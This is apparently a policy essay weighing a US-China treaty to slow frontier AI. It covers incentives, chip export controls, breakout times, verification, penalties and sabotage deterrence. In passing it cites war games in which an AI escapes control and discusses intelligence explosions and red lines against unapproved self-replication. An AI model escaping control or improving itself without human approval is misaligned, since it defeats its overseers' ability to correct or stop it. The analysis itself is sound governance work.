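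Beijing reacted badly to the most prominent recent call for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for slowing AI development worldwide and continuing to restrict chip sales to China. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (L.A. Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, 2026). Guo did not reject a slowdown itself, but Amodei had asked China to cooperate while the United States kept its lead, which Beijing was never likely to welcome. Two weeks later, after the Washington summit, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said that relations should rest on "respect,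 fairness and reciprocity" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

China's proposals would give every country a say. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting in September 2025 that all countries have the right to develop AI, with equal participation, decision-making and benefits, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed as founding members (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 of them, but he did not promise any limits on AI models.

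A treaty run by two powers would fit poorly with these proposals. China would find it hard to tell its partners that all countries have an equal right to develop AI while agreeing with the United States on how far those countries may go. It would probably want the treaty to appear to have the UN's endorsement, but the Trump administration objects to any arrangement of that sort.

China also claims that it wants specialised AI for its industries rather than an all-powerful superintelligence. If that is true, China would give up less under the MIRI draft than it seems, because the draft exempts narrow applications. But Chinese companies also build general-purpose models close to the frontier, and the draft would stop that work.

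Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in proposing "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, many of the same people called for research into verification. They do not speak for the Communist Party, but Chinese negotiators would have respected experts at home to consult. Scholars of international relations have been more cautious. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the leaders' May summit in Beijing with a more pragmatic approach to AI but notes that competition over advanced technology is still intensifying.

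### What Washington has said

Trump talks as if the first table were the right one. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that in the same month he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a speakerphone at a conference, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". If he believes this, he has no reason to give up the chance of winning alone.

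By November Trump had softened a little. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told NBC that the two had agreed at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, crediting Reuters). In the summit speech in which he rejected "globalist" regulation, he called AI almost entirely positive (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

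Trump's worry about coming second is more promising for a treaty than his other remarks, because it is an objection to holding back alone, the outcome rated 1 in the first table, which a verified agreement is meant to prevent. His claim that China has no guardrails, which he put in September as "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Safak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*), is at least too simple. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's.

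Bessent, who leads the talks with China, wants to cooperate on safety without giving up any advantage. According to The Straits Times, he said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Neither government, then, seems to believe that it is in an assurance game. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and think that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they hold these views, but hopes that accidents will change their minds. His team has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, though usually only after an AI had escaped control and it was too late. The players were not heads of government, so the games are weak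 evidence of how likely real leaders are to change course. But they suggest that people who start out racing can change their minds quickly once frightened.

### What each side would gain and pay

The terms most likely to attract China are expensive for the United States, and the reverse is often true too.

| Term of the deal | For China | For the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China, or a guaranteed share of compute | Computing power that it cannot yet make or buy | Loses part of its largest advantage |
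| Relief from export controls | Better chips and chipmaking equipment | Loses its main form of pressure |
| Open research | Sees how American laboratories train their models | Loses its lead in algorithms, but sees Chinese methods |
| Joint decisions | Equal standing | Shares control over its own companies |
| A common ceiling | Protection from a lead it may be unable to close | Gives up the chance of an outright win, but cannot be overtaken |
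| Inspections | Exposes military sites and chip suppliers | Exposes military sites and company secrets |
| No new open-weight models at the frontier | Loses a way to win users and friends abroad | Loses less, since its best models are mostly closed |
| Limits on chip production | Slows the industry that is meant to end its dependence | Keeps its lead in compute |

A guaranteed share of compute would be the most valuable of these concessions to China. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical joint US-China laboratory called OpenSeek, whose two owners would split its inference compute roughly equally. Dividing the world's existing chips equally between the two countries would be far harder. If the United States has 75% of them and China 15%, the United States would have to give China two-fifths of its chips.

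Dividing only new chips would also erode the American lead quickly, even though it sounds much milder. China now has a sixth of the two countries' combined stock. If each country got half of the new chips, China would have a third by the time the stock had doubled, which takes about seven months at the recent pace, and about 42% after another doubling. Plan A avoids this by locking in a larger American share.

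Under Plan A, the United States would lose its lead in algorithms because research would be open. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China" and a reason for Beijing to sign. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies and already gets much of this research. If he is right, the concession would be smaller than Washington thinks, and Beijing would gain less from it. China would gain most if American companies have kept their secrets well, but Washington would then be least willing to make the concession.

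Openness would also create political problems for China. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Plan A would publish the training records that show how companies comply. The OpenSeek proposal partly addresses this with one shared base model and a separate version for each country's politics, but under Plan A foreigners could still read how the Chinese version had been trained.

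Plan A's ceiling on AI would let Chinese companies catch up while American companies waited at the limit. The MIRI draft, by contrast, allows no new frontier models, so whoever was ahead when it took effect would stay ahead, perhaps for decades. That makes the draft easier for Washington to accept than Plan A, but harder for Beijing unless China gets more chips or something else in return.

Xi has made open-source AI part of China's appeal to developing countries, so he would probably resist Plan A's ban on new open-weight frontier models. The ban may be one of the easier terms to trade. Replying to the critical essay *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo wrote that the plan would "still work OK" without it. However, dropping the ban would give covert projects and terrorists better models to start from.

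A complete register of China's chips would show not only where they are but also how smuggled ones had arrived, which could expose dealers and foreign partners to American prosecution. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, doubts that China would want a discussion that draws attention to its spying or endangers its supply networks. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would reduce the risk of prosecution, but Congress would have to accept that some smugglers would go free.

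The United States has more to trade because it is ahead, and Kokotajlo guesses that it is less likely than China to want a deal. He argues for signing anyway, partly because of the risk of losing control of AI. He also argues that a race could tempt a frightened rival into war, and that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to end American democracy. He thinks these dangers should worry nearly everyone, including soldiers and employees of the AI companies. He makes exceptions for the president and the companies' chief executives, who might hope to control the superintelligence themselves. The president is an awkward exception, because a president would have to sign the treaty.

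A slowdown would also hurt investors. When Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, large technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in market value in one day. A treaty that limited the use of Nvidia's products would probably depress share prices for longer, and Trump has been reluctant to endanger the technology boom.

### Chip exports as leverage

Export controls give Washington something to offer because China would gain so much from their removal. Daniel Remler of CNAS, quoted in the same L.A. Times report, calls them "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" and expects Chinese officials to raise them whether or not the Americans want to discuss them. The two countries have traded concessions on export controls before. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased some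 chip controls while China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

The argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips and to distrust anything that resembles American tracking. Beijing has reason to be suspicious. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden administration's controls as containment, driven partly by a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. A government that thinks it is being contained will expect a chip register to be used to decide what to restrict next. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would even look like for Beijing while Washington restricts its access to the most advanced chips.

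Kokotajlo objects to the controls for a more practical reason. They create smuggling, which could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. Beijing might then sign a treaty in good faith but fail to account for several hundred thousand chips, and Washington might not believe its explanation. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

The sales of Nvidia's H200 are the nearest thing to a test. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell series, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* reports his supporters' argument that the sales would take revenue from Huawei and so slow the growth of China's chip industry. The council thinks the sales endanger the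 United States' main advantage.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so if China had 15% of the world's computing power at the start of the year, the approved chips alone would have increased its total by roughly two-fifths. They also equal nearly twice the output Huawei planned for 2026.

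Despite the approval, Nvidia describes its shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped. Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he says is trying to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. Beijing has held buyers back before. When Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, China's internet regulator banned Chinese firms from buying it, citing security. The Atlantic Council's analysis leaves open whether the ban was meant to protect Chinese chipmakers or to hold out for something better.

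The applications suggest that sellers expected Chinese companies to want American chips in large numbers. The low sales suggest that the Chinese government, which would have to sign a treaty, wants them less, at least if they are second-rate and the United States can cut off the supply. Strict American conditions and a licensing process that took more than half a year may also explain some of the shortfall. The H200 is a poor test of what China would concede to get the best chips. Bessent called Blackwell the "crown jewel" in November 2025 and said that China might get it once Nvidia had moved two, three or four steps ahead (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments*). The United States also asked for a share of the revenue in return for the H200, rather than any limit on AI.

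American policy has also changed too often for a promise of relief from export controls to be worth much. Within 20 months the administration announced a ban on the H20, lifted it, allowed the H200 and then tightened the rules again. The November 2026 rule makes overseas data centres identify the users behind their Chinese customers before getting chips, and requires more licences for sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. If they mean it, the controls may slow China down but can't be used as leverage for a treaty.

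The export controls will also lose value as China's own industry grows. If Huawei met its 2026 plan and doubled its output the next year, it would make about 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, more than all the H200-class chips Washington had approved. If the United States wants to trade the controls for a treaty, it should therefore do so early. It could release chips in batches, each after inspectors had confirmed another part of China's register. Unlike smuggled chips, these would enter the register with known serial numbers. Washington could not take back a batch once China had it, so keeping batches small would limit the loss if China stopped cooperating.

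### Would either side accept Plan A?

Friedman argues that both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but that this shared fear does not settle which of them keeps the lead. To bring China in, Plan A offers it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If negotiators changed the terms to preserve a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the treaty as containment enforced by technology. Better inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that both sides were complying with terms one of them disliked.

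The essay *AI 2040* adds that China may not think it needs a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and says it is unclear whether the gap will grow or whether eight months would be decisive. China, meanwhile, leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. For a treaty to happen, its leaders would have to conclude within a few years that China needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid being left behind.

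Both countries would also be accepting a definite danger in place of an uncertain one. Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. The essay points out that a country less dependent on AI chips could gain by starting such an exchange of attacks. American officials might fear that China was that country, and Chinese officials might fear an erratic American president.

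Kokotajlo concedes that the argument for why China would sign would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he replies that the United States would then have more reason to sign, since whoever is falling behind wants a deal more.

That reply is incomplete, because both countries have to sign a treaty. Using the numbers from the first table and leaving aside loss of control, suppose that a race has one winner, who gets 4, and one loser, who gets 1, while mutual restraint gives each country 3. A country should then prefer restraint unless it thinks its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If both put their chances at 50%, both should sign. If both agree that the United States has an 80% chance, only China should. If the United States is 80% sure of winning through better chips and China is 70% sure of winning in the long run, neither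 will sign, although they cannot both be right. Public evidence about how close the race is could therefore help a treaty as much as evidence about the race's dangers.

Kokotajlo has no strong view on how the two sides should divide the gains, and says that anyone who finds Plan A too generous to China can propose a less generous version. This answers Friedman only if there is a version both countries would accept. A plausible candidate is a larger American share of compute in return for open research. It would leave China behind in hardware but informed about methods, and each government could present that as a success.

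He also argues that political limits can change quickly. The Trump administration went from treating AI licensing as a terrible idea to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models over safety concerns. That is a good reason not to call anything impossible, but a government can restrict a company at home in a day, while a treaty would need China's consent.

The AI Futures Project gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will be adopted, so it expects the plan to fail. Its announcement of the plan, also titled *AI 2040*, still calls it "plausible enough to aim for". Critics could accept that estimate and still think the effort misdirected. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers consider a grand bargain on AI "neither realistic nor desirable" and recommend talks confined to the most extreme risks, such as misuse that neither government can contain alone.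 Such talks would require much less of both sides, but they would leave the race unchanged.

Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think it depends too much on China. He would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%. If American progress slowed by 50% and China continued at full speed, an eight-month US lead would disappear in 16 months. Kokotajlo expects China to slow down too, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work. If he is wrong, the United States would give up its lead and get nothing in return, but it could see the gap closing and reverse the rule on its own.

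## Breach, withdrawal and penalties

A government that signs the treaty may later be tempted to break it. If it weighs only costs and benefits, it will comply as long as:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a government could gain 10 points of commercial advantage by letting a company exceed a training limit, but would lose 30 points to sanctions if caught. With the 65% chance of detection from one of the earlier inspection examples, the expected loss is 19.5 points, which exceeds the gain. But if the violation would bring a decisive lead in AI, worth 1,000 points, the penalty would have to exceed 1,538 points to deter it. No trade sanction comes close to that, and a state with a decisive lead might be able to ignore penalties altogether.

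This formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even after being caught. If the other parties can stop the project in time, cheating pays only when nobody notices, and the condition becomes:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > chance of escaping detection × gain from cheating

The penalty for seeking a decisive lead would still have to exceed 538 points if the chance of detection were 65%, but just over 10 points would be enough at 99%. Catching cheats early and undoing what they have gained is therefore much more effective than punishing them harshly.

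The apparent gain from a breach depends on the government. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware, and so benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Beijing could suspect the same of an American president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything.

### Breakout time

Diplomats used "breakout time" to mean how long Iran would need to make enough nuclear material for one bomb. By American estimates, the 2015 agreement lengthened it from two or three months to about a year. Under an AI treaty, breakout time is the time between breaking the rules and gaining a dangerous lead. The training run is the easiest part of that time to calculate.

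Suppose that a state expels the inspectors and keeps 5 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly China's present stock if it has 9–15% of a world total of 45 million. At the 35% utilisation used earlier, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take:

10²⁸ ÷ (5,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days

That run would use about 20 times as much compute as Grok 4's. The same chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten minutes. The United States, with about 34 million H100-equivalents, could finish the larger run in ten days.

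Nobody knows whether 10²⁸ FLOP would produce a dangerous lead. The state would also need time to connect chips that had been serving customers at separate sites and to improve the model after the main run, but it could prepare the code and data before expelling anyone. If algorithms became three times as efficient over a year of the treaty, the state could reach the same capability in 22 days.

Plan A would shorten breakout time further because it lets the world keep building data centres, adding computing power that Forethought calls "dry tinder". In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033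 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also use every technique that companies had published but regulators had banned.

Other governments would notice the expulsion of inspectors at once. They have usually taken much longer to agree on a response.

### How earlier agreements ended

In 1993 nuclear inspectors asked to visit two undeclared North Korean sites because the country's plutonium figures were inconsistent. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. The next month it left the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that the 89 days it had served in 1993 still counted. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Nearly four years had passed since the expulsion,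 enough time for 20 consecutive AI training runs of 66 days each. Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for penalising a state after it leaves a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's commission consisted only of the parties, so nobody could settle the dispute. The United States left in August 2019. Axios' *Nuclear free-for-all* (2020) attributes the withdrawal to Russian violations. In 2025 Russia said that it would no longer observe the limits either. The penalty for Russia's breach was that the United States could build the same missiles. If the only penalty for breaching an AI treaty were that the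 other side could resume racing, it would do little to deter a state that expected to win the race.

The Iran agreement failed although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that complying with a treaty would not stop a new US president from withdrawing from it.

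New START ended without either the United States or Russia withdrawing. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no agreement that limited the two countries' nuclear arsenals (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). Axios warned in 2020 that arms control structures might be impossible to rebuild once they collapsed.

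The MIRI draft has no expiry date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, had much the same test. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the two countries from that decision. Before leaving the MIRI treaty, a state would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such strict terms. A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal would give the other parties a clear warning.

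*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, one agreement in eight would last 30 years in good condition. The essay gives a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so, and describes a breakdown as the greater danger.

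### Who decides that a state has cheated

Suppose American analysts think a Chinese data centre is using a fifth more electricity than its declared work requires. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would notify China, the treaty's director-general and its Executive Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, perhaps by blaming a faulty cooling system. If unconvinced, the United States could ask the council for a technical review or a challenge inspection. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

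The draft sets no deadline for the council's own decisions. If the council took a week to approve the inspection, inspectors spent three days at the site and the council took another week to reach a verdict, the whole process would take about 23 days. That would leave some time to act against a 66-day breakout, but none against a ten-day one.

The accused country could stop the process altogether by vetoing a challenge inspection, which needs the consensus of the council, and the council would begin with only the United States and China. The treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a majority vote instead, which would avoid this if the two powers accepted it. Appealing to the UN Security Council would not help, because both countries have a veto there too.

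The MIRI draft, however, lets a party with credible evidence use force without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. China could therefore veto an inspection that might show an air strike to be unnecessary, but it could not veto the strike.

The treaty could let every challenge inspection go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it. The Iran nuclear agreement had a similar rule for sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not use a veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would reduce the scope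 for harassment.

While the two sides examined the evidence, the operator could switch off the disputed chips. At the earlier figure of $39 million a day for 100,000 chips, a week's pause would cost about $270 million. The treaty should require compensation for the owner if inspectors find nothing. Making the accuser pay it would also discourage frivolous accusations. These measures would not force a great power to comply, but they would make a refusal easier to recognise.

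### Shutdown controls and data centres abroad

Plan A would give each country control over the other's chips so that violations could be punished faster. American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips would depend on American messages in the same way. If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The MIRI draft leaves similar controls as an option. Its commentary mentions switches that would permanently disable a rival's chips, and licences that several countries would have to renew.

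A temporary shutdown is safer than destruction because someone can reverse a mistake. But if each message permitted the 5 million chips in the breakout example to run for a week, they could do about 10²⁷ FLOP after the last message, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Daily messages would reduce that to about a seventh, but a brief communications failure could then stop AI services across a country.

Either government could also withhold messages to win a trade dispute, although the other could respond by doing the same. Forethought warns that a state planning to cheat might secretly disable the controls first. Inspectors could test for this by withholding messages from a random sample of chips and checking that those chips stopped working, but a state could still tamper with the controls after the test.

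As a second safeguard, Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to the co-author's essay, the owners could not defend these sites against a nearby rival, but they could destroy the chips as they left to keep the rival from capturing them. Sites further from the rival would be easier to defend and therefore more likely to cause a war. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", so that both could roughly restore the balance of power from before the deal.

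This reserve could discourage honest enforcement. By Forethought's account, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the reserves and China 8%. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed their other chips, the American advantage would grow from less than double to tenfold. China would therefore have a strong reason to overlook American cheating, and the United States might be tempted to invent a Chinese violation.

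The host countries might not cooperate either. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as strategically convenient and neglects their interests. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that Gulf states hosting American chips could try to seize them if AI became important enough. A seizure in Mongolia might look to Washington like a Chinese operation and set off the destruction that both sides wanted to avoid.

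Forethought mainly doubts whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own data centres and join the race. The Americans might already have copied their new model and algorithms elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the victim from enforcing the treaty.

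Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a false alarm. In the earlier example of checks at 200 sites, harmless faults alone caused 20 failed checks a day. An automatic system would therefore need far stronger evidence than a failed check, and gathering it would take up some of the time automation was meant to save.

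### Sanctions, lost chips and force

Except in emergencies, states under the MIRI draft would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply would not stop a 66-day training run on chips it already had, but it would matter over a longer period. If the world's stock kept doubling every seven months, a country that held a small share and received no new chips for 14 months would end up with about a quarter of that share. A cutoff could work well against a country that depends on imports, but less well against China, which makes its own chips. Washington could also use an alleged violation as an excuse to hold back a competitor, as Beijing already suspects it of doing. And if China lost access to Taiwan's chips, it would have less to lose from a war that damaged TSMC's factories.

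If these penalties failed, the MIRI draft would permit "protective actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. A state could go only as far as necessary and would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating these rules openly would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder.

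Precedents for the use of force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the 2025 strikes on Iran. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and Iran still fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the day after the American strikes. China or the United States would probably retaliate for an attack on its own territory, even if it had promised in a treaty not to. The threat of force is therefore less credible against these two countries, which have most of the chips, than against countries with few.

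### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's destruction of data centres as a version of the same idea. Unlike MAIM, Plan A would get both countries' consent in advance and move the chips to where the rival could easily reach them.

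MAIM avoids the problem of vetoes because each government would act on its own intelligence. It would also need no vote in Congress or years of work on inspection equipment. But without inspectors, governments would know less about what they were attacking. In *AI 2040*, a critic of Plan A points out that radar can show a rival's missile launch, and both sides know it, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. This objection applies even more strongly to MAIM. A government could mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance, or attack a competitor's industry and claim to have made that mistake.

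Sabotage may also delay a programme only briefly. Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but five years later Iran's nuclear programme was still large enough that other countries negotiated limits on it. A state that expected sabotage would store copies of its models elsewhere, bury its data centres or divide them among many sites. Those precautions would make a chip register harder to check if the two countries later wanted a treaty.

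A failed or misdirected attack could start a war, particularly if the victim mistook it for the first stage of a larger one. A treaty would not remove this danger, since both countries would still be able to sabotage each other. But an alarmed government could ask to inspect the suspicious site before attacking, and would have better grounds for concern if its rival refused.
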